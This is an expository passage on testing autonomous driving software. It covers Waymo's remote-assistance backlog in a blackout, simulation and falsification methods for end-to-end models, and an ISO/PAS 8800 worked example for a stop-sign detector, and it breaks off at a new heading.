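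The city's transportation authority, SFCTA, describes a more serious disruption. Waymo's cars held up an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. Staff had to retrieve cars in at least 63 cases, which agrees with Waymo's remaining 4%. SFCTA also reports more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but it seems to have counted stops rather than cars. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and that emergency staff once waited on hold for 53 minutes.

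Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, so it can respond sooner. It can also mark a region as having a blackout, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests. This should help with the backlog, but cars now cross more dark junctions without a human check. The effect on safety depends on how often agents used to tell a car not to go. If they almost always approved what the car planned to do, the checks mostly caused delay.

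### Why one car cannot show a fleet's failure

Requests for remote assistance form a queue, which grows when the fleet sends them faster than agents can answer. Suppose that during a blackout each car sends two requests per hour while it is driving, an agent needs 30 seconds for each request, and five agents are on duty. The agents can answer 600 requests an hour, which is as many as 300 moving cars would send. These numbers are invented, because Waymo would not tell San Francisco's supervisors the ratio of remote staff to cars.

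| Cars in the blackout | Requests per hour if no car has to wait | Cars waiting for an answer | Time to get an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | At most 1 | 30 seconds |
| 200 | 400 | A few | Under a minute |
| 400 | 800 | About 100 | About 10 minutes |
| 800 | 1,600 | About 500 | About 50 minutes |

With 800 cars, requests arrive faster than the agents can answer them, and the queue grows. A waiting car sends no new requests, so the queue stops growing once 500 cars are stopped at junctions and the 300 still driving send only the 600 requests that the agents can handle. The software is the same in every row of the table, but a car that works perfectly on an empty street at night will stall under the conditions in the last row.

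More trials with one car would not help. Suppose Waymo had sent a single car through 7,000 dark signals on quiet nights without a failure. By the rule of three, its failure rate would be below about one in 2,300, but only while agents are free, as one would have been in every trial. During a blackout the cars' failures are not independent, because each car that asks for help makes the others wait longer.

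Stalled robotaxis also blocked one another, according to a commentary from Stanford CIS, so someone may have to free them in a particular order. This problem arises only when there is more than one robotaxi, and it is difficult to solve if the software and the remote agents treat each car separately.

Philip Koopman called the blackout an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars, according to Fortune (2025). This is mostly right, since Waymo's managers already knew that afternoon that the lights were out and could have reduced the number of cars in the area. But the software's design also contributed. Waymo's engineers had programmed the cars to wait for an answer, and they could have set a time limit after which a car would cross carefully or pull over. Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*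 (2025) quotes Cummings as saying that the outage showed the need to regulate remote assistance.

### Tests that could have found each problem

The school-bus fault was a gap in behaviour shared by every car with the August release, so one car and one bus could have revealed it if the tester had chosen the right situation. Since the fault appeared with a particular release, Waymo could have run its recorded bus encounters through the old and new software and listed every case in which only the new version moved while the stop arm was out. A fleet with thousands of encounters a week has plenty of recordings, although a replay becomes less reliable once the new software acts differently from the recorded car. Waymo could then have staged the doubtful cases with a real bus. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026) includes a photograph of Waymo testing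 its software on Austin's school buses in December 2025, but this was after the recall.

The remote agents needed a separate test. Waymo could have mixed recorded scenes of buses with active signals into their normal work and counted the wrong answers. The test would have to be large, since a short run of correct answers proves little. It should also use the same screen and question that agents see in service.

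The blackout exposed a gap in Waymo's capacity to answer its cars' requests, which no test of an individual car could have revealed. A spreadsheet like the table above would have shown the danger if it had used Waymo's real staffing and the request rate from an earlier, smaller outage. A load test would have been more convincing. Waymo could have simulated several hundred cars at dark signals and sent their requests to real agents while calls from the fire department were also arriving. It could then have used the results to limit the number of cars in an area based on how many agents were on duty.

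Waymo told the supervisors that it can add remote staff as demand rises, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?*. A load test would show whether it can add them quickly enough. In December, less than an hour passed between the surge in requests and the suspension of service. Waymo needs to repeat the bus tests whenever it changes the software, and the load test whenever the fleet grows, even if the software hasn't changed. Claims Journal has carried reports that Waymo plans to expand to 20,000 cars.

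## End-to-end driving models and how they are tested in simulation

Several tests that could have prevented the earlier crashes depend on software with separate stages. In Uber's software, one program labeled a pedestrian and another used the label to predict the pedestrian's path, so engineers could have changed the label and checked the predicted path. An end-to-end model is a single trained network, so it may have no label to change.

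When perception and planning are separate stages, engineers can compare the perception stage's list of objects with what was on the road. They can also test the planner without producing images by giving it a list they wrote themselves, such as one with a cyclist 12 metres ahead. The layers of an end-to-end model pass only long rows of numbers to each other, and nobody has specified what each number means. Engineers therefore lose most of the V-model's unit and integration tests and are left with tests of the whole system. After a crash, they cannot readily tell whether the network missed the cyclist or detected the cyclist and chose a bad path. They also cannot correct a single rule, as Waymo seems to have done for school buses, and have to retrain the whole network instead.

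But removing the interfaces also removes the faults in them. In Tempe, Uber's software lost a pedestrian's earlier positions in the handover from one stage to the next, and a network without that handover cannot fail in the same way. *Alpamayo-R1* (NVIDIA, 2025), which describes the chipmaker's driving model, adds that developers can use large amounts of data to improve all parts of an end-to-end model together. But it says these models remain fragile in rare and dangerous situations, for which there are few training examples.

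### Designs that leave something to inspect

NVIDIA's model takes images from several cameras and the car's recent motion. It generates a short text explaining the next manoeuvre, then a path of 64 points covering about six seconds. The text has to link something in the scene to a decision, such as slowing down because a car is merging. In simulation, the model left the road 35% less often and had 25% fewer close encounters than a version that produced only a path.

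Testers can compare the text with the scene, but the text is not an independent measurement because the same network produces both the text and the path. The text and path can also disagree. NVIDIA reports that further training improved their consistency by 37%. A tester therefore needs to check both whether the text mentions the merging car and whether the path has the vehicle slow down for it.

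Waymo's *Demonstrably safe AI for autonomous driving* (2025) describes a design that keeps more of the old structure. One part of its "Foundation Model" uses camera, lidar and radar data to identify objects and their properties, while another interprets unusual scenes. A decoder then predicts what other road users will do and generates a path, according to the passage reproduced in *AI driver learns in simulated environments*, a forum post. *Waymo Safety Methodology*, an outside summary, explains that Waymo can train these parts together and still use explicit objects and road features for safety checks.

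A separate validation layer checks each path the model proposes. This resembles the "safety cage" that Borg and colleagues recommended, but theirs was a conventional program. Waymo (2026) describes its layer as AI-based, although *Waymo AI*, a set of outside notes on the 2025 post, presumed that it was not learned. If Waymo trained the layer on the same recordings as the driving model, both might fail in the same situations. Engineers can at least test the layer separately by giving it thousands of paths that run into objects and counting how many it accepts.

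Waymo argues that a pure end-to-end model risks failures that nobody can explain. Srikanth Thirumalai, its head of onboard software, said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that even the best AI models still hallucinate. He was defending Waymo's approach against its rivals, but NVIDIA evidently also wants an output that people can read.

### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

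In an open-loop test, engineers feed the model a recorded drive and compare its planned path with the one the human driver took. The model's output never moves the car, so the next image shows the road from wherever the human driver was, even if the model's planned path left the road.

If a model points the car half a degree too far left at 15 metres per second, the car would be 13 cm off its line after one second. In an open-loop test, the error does not build up because the next image still shows the view from the original line. In a closed-loop test, a simulator moves the car along the model's path and produces the next image from the new position. If the model does not correct the error, the car is 1.3 metres off its line after ten seconds and probably crossing a lane marking. The model may well fail to correct it, because it learned from human drivers who seldom drifted that far.

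Open-loop scores are therefore a poor guide to how well a model drives. *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (2026) reports a large gap between open-loop and closed-loop results for the kind of path generator that is now most common. In *Sim2Val*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds of result on a public set of driving scenes. One measure of danger at intersections was how often the car came within a second of a collision. The correlation between open-loop and closed-loop results on this measure was 0.43, so the open-loop result accounted for only about 18% of the variation in the closed-loop one.

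Many closed-loop tests are only partly closed, because the other vehicles do not react to the tested car. *Lao Siji* (2026), which adapts the open-source driving software openpilot, uses a simulator that reconstructs recorded scenes and renders them from the car's new position. The other vehicles repeat their recorded movements, so a driver behind will not brake if the tested car slows down. A run scores zero if the car causes a collision, leaves the road or strays at least 4 metres from its route. Otherwise it gets full marks for covering 80% of the recorded distance. Cummings suspects that phantom braking, in which a car brakes hard for no reason, plays a part in many rear-end crashes. A model that did this could presumably still get full marks, since a collision from behind would not normally be its fault.

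Developers collect test scenarios in libraries. They write some by hand, generate others by varying a few parameters, and reconstruct the rest from recordings or crash reports. *DriveE2E* (2025) used roadside sensors to record traffic at real intersections and rebuilt it in CARLA, a widely used simulator. Rerunning the whole library after every software release is a good way to check that the vehicle still handles known scenarios safely, but developers have to search for unknown ones.

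### Searching for a crash when a car cuts in

Falsification is a search for a scenario in which the system fails. The tester describes each scenario with a list of parameters $x$ and defines a safety margin $r(x)$, which is negative when the car crashes. A search program looks for the $x$ with the lowest margin and reports a failure if $r(x)<0$.

Take a car that cuts in from the next lane. Let $g$ be the gap in metres when it enters the lane and $v$ the closing speed, meaning how much faster the tested car is travelling. If the tested car reacts after $\tau$ seconds and then brakes at 7 m/s², while the other car keeps a constant speed, the margin is

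$$r(g,v) = g - v\tau - \frac{v^2}{2 \times 7}.$$

The middle term is the distance the car closes before it brakes, and the last is the distance it closes while braking. With a reaction time of half a second:

| Gap (m) | Closing speed (m/s) | Margin (m) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 5 | 25.7 | Safe |
| 20 | 10 | 7.9 | Safe |
| 20 | 15 | −3.6 | Crash, though instant braking would have prevented it |
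| 10 | 15 | −13.6 | Crash that no braking at this rate could prevent |

If the reaction time were always the same, engineers could solve the equation and would not need a search. But a learned model's reaction time may depend on the scene in ways nobody has written down. Suppose the model takes two seconds to react, instead of half a second, when the gap is 18 to 20 metres and the closing speed is 9 to 11 m/s. Every cut-in within those ranges then ends in a crash, including the one in the second row of the table. If the tester draws gaps between 5 and 55 metres and closing speeds between 0 and 20 m/s at random, these crashes make up 0.4% of the possibilities, and 200 runs have a 45% chance of missing them all.

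A search program finds more failures when it runs more tests near the lowest margins it has found. Naziri and Stocco (2025), in *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, tried this with near misses in CARLA, on both end-to-end systems and systems with separate stages. Their method exposed more than twice as many failures as random testing. It works only if margins shrink as the search approaches a failure. If the model reacts normally at a gap of 20.1 metres but very slowly at 20.0, the margins in neighbouring runs don't show that a failure is close, and the search can find it only by chance.

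The tester also has to limit the search to plausible scenarios. Otherwise the search will return cut-ins like the one in the last row, from which the tester learns little about the software. Even the useful failures are often near-duplicates. *Dynasto* (2026) gives the example of two cut-ins with slightly different sideways positions, and groups such failures before counting them.

### Falsification of a commercial lorry's software

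*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) also used a cut-in as its test case. Researchers at Stanford and the lorry developer Torc Robotics tested commercial driving software in a simulator, keeping the other vehicle's movement fixed and searching over errors in its perceived position. The errors along the road had a standard deviation of 1 metre plus 2% of the distance, so 2 metres for a vehicle 50 metres ahead.

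| Method | Evaluation runs | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 2,000 | 0 |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% of runs |
| Diffusion-based search | 300 | 3.1% of runs |

Adaptive stress testing uses reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, to teach a program which errors cause collisions. It mostly found variations of one pattern. The diffusion-based search repeatedly trains a generative model on the most dangerous errors found so far. It found fewer collisions than adaptive stress testing, but they were more varied and more probable. Both methods also needed 1,000 training runs, but even counting those, they used fewer runs than the random test, which found no collisions.

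None of these percentages is a crash rate for the lorry, because the search methods choose bad errors on purpose. By the rule of three, the random test shows that collisions occur in fewer than about 0.15% of such cut-ins, provided that the assumed errors are realistic. Warner and colleagues chose these errors as an upper limit for a sensor specification and did not measure them. They also treated each moment's error as independent of the last, which makes persistent errors extremely improbable in their model. Such errors would be quite ordinary on the road, where a badly calibrated camera might place a vehicle too far left for minutes.

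The researchers classed four of the nine collisions from the diffusion-based search as unavoidable, because the lorry would have had to brake harder than 7 m/s². They attributed the other five to the planner, so those five are the useful ones for an engineer.

The lorry's planner receives the positions of other vehicles as a separate input, so the researchers could add errors to those positions. A pure end-to-end model has no such input, so the search would have to alter the images or the scene. This is slower and makes the result depend on how realistic the images are.

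### Tracing the cause of a simulated crash

When a search finds a collision in a scene with a dozen objects, engineers still need to know which of them contributed to it. In *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality*, Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues (2026) remove objects from the scene and rerun the simulation. Their explanation is the smallest set of objects that still produces the same crash.

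Suppose the car hits a vehicle that cuts in while a lorry drives alongside and a van is parked ahead. If removing the lorry prevents the crash but removing the van doesn't, the explanation is the vehicle that cut in and the lorry, which may have hidden it. A different crash, such as the car hitting the van once the lorry is gone, doesn't count. The method also ignores objects that the car's sensors never registered.

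The team, mostly at King's College London, tested this on 32 crashes of a neural-network-controlled car on a simple simulated track with 6 to 15 round obstacles. The typical explanation had two or three obstacles. With 15 obstacles, trying every combination took a median of 1,152 simulation runs. A guided version first removes obstacles at random to estimate which ones matter, then tries those first. It needed 399 runs, including 200 preliminary ones, and still found the smallest explanation. With only six obstacles, the guided version took more runs than trying every combination, 237 against 64.

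The Brighter Side of News' *Why do self-driving cars crash?* repeated the team's claim that the method needs "orders of magnitude" less computation. The published results support this only for a faster version that doesn't look for the smallest explanation, and only if the preliminary runs aren't counted. With those runs included, the faster version needed about a tenth as many runs with 15 obstacles, and its typical explanation contained nine or ten obstacles instead of three.

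Deleting an obstacle is a crude change, since a crash may depend on a half-metre difference in the obstacle's position. Yaacov, Kelly and colleagues (2026) therefore moved obstacles instead in *Causal Analysis of Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Continuous Inputs*, and gave more weight to those where a small shift prevented the crash. In one example, removing any of five obstacles prevented the crash, so the older method ranked all five equally. The new method gave its three highest scores to the three obstacles in the actual explanation. Across two simulators, with 100 crashes for each type of track, the new ranking reduced the number of runs needed.

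Elimelech says in King's College London's *Driverless cars are on the rise now we know why they crash* that failure statistics cannot explain why a car made a specific error. His method identifies the objects that led to the crash, but not what in the network made the car steer into them, so it doesn't show what to retrain. It treats the software as a closed box, so it suits end-to-end models, but it needs a simulator that can reproduce the crash. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026) notes that other diagnostic tools need one too, and proposes working from the incident recording alone.

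### How well simulation predicts the road

All these methods assume that a crash or a pass in the simulator indicates how the software would perform on the road. Luo and colleagues, most of them at NVIDIA, tested this by pairing real drives with simulated versions, using the same driving software in both. They reconstructed 138 events at intersections and 75 on curvy roads in the simulator. At intersections, the correlation between simulated and real results for the closest distance to another vehicle was 0.995.

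Such a correlation lets a developer use fewer real drives. The developer averages a large number of simulated results and corrects the average by the typical difference between the paired real and simulated drives. With $n$ pairs, $k$ additional simulated drives and a correlation $\rho$, the variance of the estimate falls to a fraction

$$1-\frac{k}{k+n}\rho^2$$

of what the $n$ real drives alone would give. Here $n$ was 138 and $k$ was 781, so the fraction is about 0.16. The researchers calculated that they would otherwise have needed 807 real drives for the same precision. With a four-legged robot the correlation was only 0.07, and simulation saved almost nothing.

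The driving result is impressive, but the test conditions were favourable to the simulator. The simulator rebuilt drives that had already taken place with the same software, and the closest distance to another car depends largely on the traffic, which came from the recording. New software that chooses a different path would be a harder test. The method estimates averages, and Luo and colleagues stress that rare, severe events need separate treatment.

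*Keep or Roll Back?* (Huang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) reports a harder test of ReCogDrive, an end-to-end research model. ReCogDrive's developers trained one version to imitate human drivers and trained another further to raise its score on NAVSIM, a benchmark based on recorded drives. The imitation version scored 0.861 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the further-trained version scored 0.904. The researchers then installed both in a full-size electric van and compared them in paired runs along a 144-metre route with a left curve, at no more than 4 m/s. The safety driver did not know which version was driving.

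The version with the higher score got further in all six pairs of drives, by 10.4 metres on average. If the versions were equally good, the chance of this would be 1 in 64. But neither version completed the route, because the safety driver stopped all 12 drives in the first half of the curve as the van headed for the inner kerb. The benchmark had ranked the versions correctly, but one could not tell from a score of 0.904 that the model could not get this van around a bend. Neither version had trained on data from the van, so a developer's own model in its own car should do much better. Still, six pairs of drives on one curve are weak evidence even for the ranking.

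### Simulators that learn from driving data

Engineers build the roads, vehicles and lighting in a conventional simulator by hand, while a learned simulator derives them from recordings. Some learned simulators reconstruct a recorded scene and render it from new positions, and others generate new scenes. Learned simulators are most useful for rare events. If a fleet has recorded one dangerous cut-in, at 20 metres in daylight, engineers can produce hundreds of versions with shorter gaps, rain or low sun, and the images look more realistic than hand-built graphics.

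The simulator and the driving model may have the same gaps because they learned from the same data. Suppose the recordings contain no case like Cruise's, in which the rear of an articulated bus slows down while its front is hidden. The driving model may predict that the rear will keep moving, and the simulator may generate a rear that does, so the car passes the test. More runs would not expose the error, because none of them would show the rear slowing down.

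Waymo has three learned systems: a "Driver", a "Simulator" and a "Critic" that scores the driving. In a talk announced by the Embedded Vision Summit, Waymo's Chen Wu called their roles complementary. According to *Waymo AI*, all three build on the same foundation model. This is efficient because they can all benefit from an improvement to that model, but they could also share its gaps. Shared gaps are more likely as a result, but not certain, because Waymo trains the systems for different tasks.

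The closest evidence comes from another part of the study by Huang and colleagues, who repeatedly retrained a driving model on its own best attempts and tested whether each new version was better. In runs that started from a publicly released model, scores rose by about 0.05 on the recordings used to evaluate each version but fell by 0.075 to 0.107 in Boston, a city absent from the training data. Scores also fell on unused recordings from the training cities, so unfamiliar streets were only part of the reason. Even with perfectly accurate scores on the evaluation recordings, the researchers' acceptance test would have kept 8 of 15 new versions, whereas it would have kept none based on the unused recordings.

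Huang and colleagues used a rule-based score, not a learned simulator, so the experiment shows only how misleading shared data can be. Their remedy would also work for simulators. Developers can set aside recordings from some cities and keep them from the teams that train the driving model and the simulator. They can also build scenes by hand from what engineers know about buses, since that knowledge doesn't come from the recordings.

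### How much evidence may come from simulation

Developers have strong practical reasons to rely on simulation. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, note that road tests endanger other road users and must cover long distances, and that a software change can require new evidence. Simulation is also cheap. The 2,000 random cut-ins in the lorry experiment took 26 hours and about $31 of rented computing time, and staging that many with a real lorry would cost far more.

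Critics object that a simulator can create false confidence if it is easier to drive in than the real road, or waste engineers' time if it produces crashes that would never happen. Lambertenghi and colleagues cite studies in which different simulators gave different results for the same driver-assistance system, and others in which only some simulated failures recurred on a physical vehicle. Their review covers 235 studies of the gap between simulation and reality. Most try to reduce the gap, usually by making traffic or sensor data more realistic. Only 61 combined different kinds of measurement, such as sensor accuracy and driving behaviour, and even these do not establish which differences change a test from a pass to a failure. Greater realism alone therefore does not make a simulated pass credible, a problem that the 2026 United Nations rules also address.

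Outsiders can check very little of this testing, because for most commercial systems the developer owns the model, the simulator and the results. *ReasonBreak* (2026), an independent test of NVIDIA's Alpamayo models, found no other publicly available driving model from industry that combined readable reasoning, planned paths and repeatable tests in simulation.

The critics' case is much stronger against simulated passes than against simulated failures. Engineers can check a simulated crash by staging it on a track, and if it was a false alarm, they have lost a day. A pass is credible only if the simulator reproduces everything that could have caused a failure, including things nobody has thought of. Engineers can reasonably use simulation to find problems and compare software versions, but a claim that a car crashes less than once in a given number of million miles needs evidence from the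 road.

Developers could measure how often their simulators pass a car that would fail in reality by restaging a random sample of simulated passes on a track and publishing the results. If the car passed all 60 of 60 track tests, that would put the share of false passes below about 5%. This method would cover only scenes that a track can reproduce, and 5% is far too high for a final safety claim, but the result would be more informative than a simulator's own realism score.

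## The ISO/PAS 8800 standard applied to a stop-sign detector

Engineers have to decide what counts as good enough before they can pass or fail a neural network, in a simulator or on the road. Participants in the Swedish workshops that Borg and colleagues described in 2018 asked which measure of accuracy a requirement should use and how much test coverage is sufficient for a neural network, but the workshops left these questions open. The researchers also surveyed 49 people who worked on safety-critical systems, 20 of them in the car industry. Twenty-nine of the 49 said their organisation found it particularly hard to verify and validate machine learning, and only 10 thought it was well prepared. The researchers expected that updating ISO 26262 would not be enough and that the industry would need new standards. ISO published one, ISO/PAS 8800, in December 2024.

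### What the specification adds

ISO 26262 deals with faults, and ISO 21448 deals with hazards that arise without a fault. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024) adapts both to components that use AI. It applies to safety-related systems in any mass-produced road vehicle except mopeds, including systems that don't monitor the road. For example, unlike ISO 21448, it covers an engine controller that uses AI to improve performance.

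The specification describes a safety lifecycle for the AI part of a vehicle. The AI team receives safety requirements from the engineers responsible for the whole vehicle and turns them into requirements it can measure on a model. It then chooses a design, specifies and collects the data, trains the model, verifies it, and validates it in the larger system. After the vehicle goes on sale, the company collects field data, and it must validate and approve the model again after any retraining. The AI team can return to an earlier step at any point, and it must tell the vehicle engineers about any conditions in which the model doesn't meet its requirements. Throughout, the team builds an assurance argument, which is a safety case for the AI part.

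The specification contains few numbers. ISO explains that AI has too many uses and changes too quickly for detailed requirements, so the document focuses on principles for arguing that a particular system is safe. Following it is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. A publicly available specification (the "PAS" in the name) needs less agreement among ISO's members than a full International Standard.

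ISO/PAS 8800 does not cover hazard analysis, which remains the job of the vehicle engineers. If they forget pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk, as Uber did, the AI team will receive no requirement about them and may follow the standard's whole lifecycle without noticing the omission.

In January 2025, BSI, the British standards body, published a worked example titled *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025). It applies one pass of the lifecycle to a neural network that finds stop signs in camera images. The example is short and leaves out some of the specification's requirements, so some of its gaps are simplifications, but others would be easy to repeat in a real project.

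### Requirements for a stop sign

The network draws a box around each sign in a video frame and labels it. Other software combines the results from successive frames, adds information from other sources and decides whether the vehicle should stop.

Hawkins starts with the vehicle. An analysis under ISO 26262 sets the acceptable number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles. Engineers compare it with the number of signs a car is likely to pass, and this gives the acceptable chance of missing one sign. They then consider the frame rate, the braking distance and the number of detections that the other software needs before it acts. The result is three safety requirements:

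- The network must detect a stop sign on the car's planned path, in the correct location, in 95% of frames in which the sign is within 80 metres.
- Where there is no stop sign, the network must not detect one "with a probability > 99% per frame".
- The position it gives must be within 1.2 metres of the true one.

Hawkins gives neither the acceptable number of misses nor the calculation, so a reader cannot check whether 95% is strict enough. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticises ISO/PAS 8800 itself for assuming that somebody has already translated the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into targets for each component, which nobody has done for Level 3 systems.

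The limit on false detections is ambiguous. It probably means the network must be right in more than 99% of the frames without a stop sign. At 30 frames per second, a network exactly at that limit would report a non-existent sign about every three seconds, and the other software would have to filter out nearly all of these false reports. But a supplier could read the sentence as forbidding only false detections that the network makes with more than 99% confidence.

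The 95% requirement has a more serious problem, because it counts frames and the car has to stop for signs. At 30 mph a car covers 80 metres in six seconds, which is about 180 frames. The three networks in this table all detect the sign in 95% of frames:

| Where the misses fall | Result on the road |
|---|---|
| At random, independently in each frame | The network practically never misses a whole sign |
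| In every frame of one sign in 20 | The network misses 5% of signs completely |
| In the first half of the approach to one sign in 10 | For 10% of signs, the car has only 40 metres left to stop |

Misses in successive frames are usually related, since a branch that hides a sign in one frame probably hides it in the next. If a car passed 100 stop signs in 1,000 miles, the second network would miss five of them. Engineers could set the requirement per sign rather than per frame, such as five detections of each sign before the car is within 50 metres. By the rule of three, they would need to test about 3,000 different signs without a failure to show that the network fails on fewer than one in 1,000.

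### Three requirements in one score

Hawkins next combines the three requirements into one score. The network's mean average precision, or mAP, must be at least 0.90.

The score depends partly on how well the network's box fits the true one. The measure of fit is intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If both boxes are 20 by 20 pixels but the network's box is 5 pixels too far right, they share 300 square pixels and together cover 500, so the IoU is 0.6. The tester counts a detection as correct if the IoU exceeds a threshold, often 0.5. The example includes no threshold, and a score of 0.90 is much harder to reach with a strict one.

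The tester then ranks the detections from most to least confident. Suppose the test images contain four stop signs, and the network makes five detections, which in order are right, right, wrong, right and wrong. Precision is the share of detections so far that are right. At the three correct detections it is 1, 1 and 3/4, and the sign that the network never found counts as zero. The average precision is

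$$\frac{1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0}{4} \approx 0.69.$$

The mAP is the mean of this figure over all the classes of object that the tester includes.

A network can meet the 0.90 threshold without meeting the requirements that threshold is based on. For example, a network that finds the sign in 90% of frames and never makes a false detection has an average precision of 0.90, but it misses twice as many frames as the first requirement allows.

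The position requirement has a similar gap. If the car estimates distance from the size of the box, a box that is 5% too small in each direction makes the sign seem about 5% too far away. The IoU is still 0.90, an excellent fit, but for a sign 80 metres away the error is about 4 metres. Hawkins acknowledges that developers have to justify the figure of 0.90, and suggests showing that any box with an IoU below 0.90 also breaks the 1.2-metre limit. For safety, they need to show the reverse, that any box that breaks the limit has an IoU below 0.90.

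Averaging over classes can hide even more. The example requirement covers only stop signs, but a team might easily average over all 43 classes in the dataset. A network that scored 0.92 on each of the other 42 classes and 0.10 on stop signs would then pass with an average of just over 0.90.

mAP is a reasonable way to compare networks during development. After choosing a network, the team could test it directly against the 95%, 99% and 1.2-metre requirements, using the confidence threshold that the car will use on the road.

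### Rain, fog, glare and damage

A second requirement for the network is that it must reach 0.90 across a range of conditions:

| Condition | Levels |
|---|---|
| Rain | None, low, medium, high |
| Fog | None, low, medium, high |
| Glare angle | None, 0, 30, 60 |
| Ambient light | Normal, bright, dark |
| Part of the sign hidden | None, 10%, 50% |
| Damage to the sign | None, minor, severe |

These make 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations. With 43 classes of sign, there are 74,304, but the dataset has only about 52,000 images. The developers need images of each "viable" combination, and some combinations, such as thick fog with strong glare, may hardly ever occur. But even if only half are viable, the dataset averages 1.4 images for each, and since most images probably show ordinary weather, many combinations will have none. Testing requires even more images. To show a failure rate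 below about 5% in every combination for stop signs alone, a team would need 60 images of each without a failure, or more than 100,000 in total.

Teams therefore have to choose which combinations to include. Software testers often settle for including every pair of conditions at least once, which takes only about 20 well-chosen combinations. But that would not guarantee an image that combines three specific conditions, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light, which Hawkins gives as an example of a case experts consider especially hard.

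The requirement does not make clear whether the network must reach 0.90 in each combination or only overall. This matters because an overall figure can hide poor performance in one condition. Suppose thick fog makes up 5% of the test frames, and the network detects the sign in 50% of those and 98% of the rest. Its overall rate is 95.6%, above the required 95% despite the misses in fog. Kuwajima and colleagues avoided this problem in 2019 by setting a separate accuracy for each condition.

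Hawkins points out that the list of conditions is simplified. It omits snow and the distance to the sign, and it doesn't define "high" rain or fog. A longer list would help, but it could not rule out blind spots.

### German images for British roads

The example is set in Britain, but the developers use pictures from German roads. They check these against five data requirements:

| Requirement | What the developers did |
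|---|---|
| Images must be representative of the car's own camera | Used a different camera with the same resolution and comparable performance |
| All signs must be ones found on UK roads | Removed images of German signs that don't apply in the UK |
| Each box must contain the whole sign, including any hidden part | Trained the staff who drew the boxes and checked a random sample |
| There must be equally many samples of each sign in the UK regulations | Merged rare wildlife warnings into one class and used fewer speed-limit signs |
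| There must be samples of each viable combination of conditions | Added synthetic images because too few showed heavy rain |

German images are defensible for stop signs, which look much the same in Germany and the UK. For other signs, removing the German ones does not add the missing British ones, and the UK regulations contain far more than 43 signs. Germans also drive on the right, so their signs mostly stand on the opposite side of the road from British ones, and a network can learn to expect signs on that side of the image.

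Hawkins notes that the images should reflect where the camera sits on the vehicle, but the developers check only resolution and performance. Borg and colleagues report that participants in the earlier Swedish workshops thought the camera position, and even the city and country, had to match, and wondered whether images from a car would suit a lorry. In the BSI example, the developers start training from a network built for an autonomous lorry.

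Merging the wildlife signs balances the dataset only by changing what the developers count. This is probably harmless here, since a car would respond to most animal warnings in the same way, but merging signs that require different responses could do damage.

Readers cannot tell whether the developers met the last requirement, because the table that should show how many images there are for each condition has dashes instead of numbers.

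The network may also have seen fewer different signs than the number of images suggests. If the camera took 30 pictures of each sign as it drove past, 52,000 images would show only about 1,700 different signs. The developers set aside 20% of the images in each class for internal tests. If they picked these at random, pictures of the same sign would end up in both the training and test sets, and the network's test score would include signs it had already seen. This is called data leakage, and *Data Leakage in Automotive Perception* (2026) cites a method for detecting it in automotive systems. Developers can avoid it by keeping all the pictures of a sign, or better, of a street, in the same set.

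### Separate verification data and a haze test

The developers train many versions of YOLO, a widely used object detector. They drop those that fail on the internal test data and choose the one with the best trade-off between missed signs and false detections. Its score on that data is probably a little too high, because the lead of the best of many versions is usually partly due to luck with those particular images.

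For this reason, people who had no part in the development create a separate set of verification images. They include extra images at the extremes of the condition table and some of the difficult combinations. This is better than holding back part of the development data, but the two teams still use the same list of conditions. If they also use the same program to generate synthetic rain, the network may pass because it has learned what that program's rain looks like.

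Fog is especially difficult for the car's sensors, so the verification team tests it separately. It adds artificial haze with a method called DeepCert, which mixes each pixel with a single haze colour:

$$\text{hazy pixel} = (1-\varepsilon) \times \text{original pixel} + \varepsilon \times \text{haze colour}.$$

The picture is unchanged at $\varepsilon = 0$ and a solid colour at $\varepsilon = 1$. The team raises $\varepsilon$ until the score falls below 0.90. The chosen network's score stays at or above 0.90 up to $\varepsilon = 0.5$.

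A haze level of 0.5 does not correspond to any one density of fog. In real fog, an object's contrast falls exponentially with its distance $d$, so the share that remains is $1-\varepsilon = e^{-\beta d}$, where $\beta$ depends on the fog. Visibility $V$ is commonly defined as the distance at which 5% of the contrast remains, which gives $\beta \approx 3/V$. For $\varepsilon = 0.5$,

$$V \approx \frac{3d}{\ln 2} \approx 4.3\,d.$$

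For a sign 80 metres away, the network has therefore passed in fairly light fog, with a visibility of about 350 metres. For a sign 20 metres away, the same haze level corresponds to a visibility of about 90 metres. Whether the network meets its requirement depends on what "high" fog means, which the example does not define.

Hawkins wants the verification to show that the network spots stop signs in fog at least as well as a competent human driver, but reports no results for humans. The team could get these results by showing drivers the same hazy pictures for a fraction of a second each.

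Researchers developed the method for image classifiers, which name the object in a picture without having to locate it. In *DeepCert* (2021), one network performed fairly well under haze but poorly under changes in contrast, so a pass on one condition is little evidence about another. Haze seemed to have almost no effect on one class of image, but only because the networks assigned every solid-colour picture to that class. One of the paper's networks is called 3B, as is the network chosen in the BSI example, so the published haze curve may belong to a classifier and not to a stop-sign detector.

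Hawkins suggests that if the network cannot cope with thick fog, the vehicle engineers could restrict the car to lighter fog. This is a sensible use of the result, provided the car can measure how thick the fog is.

### What an assessor can now check

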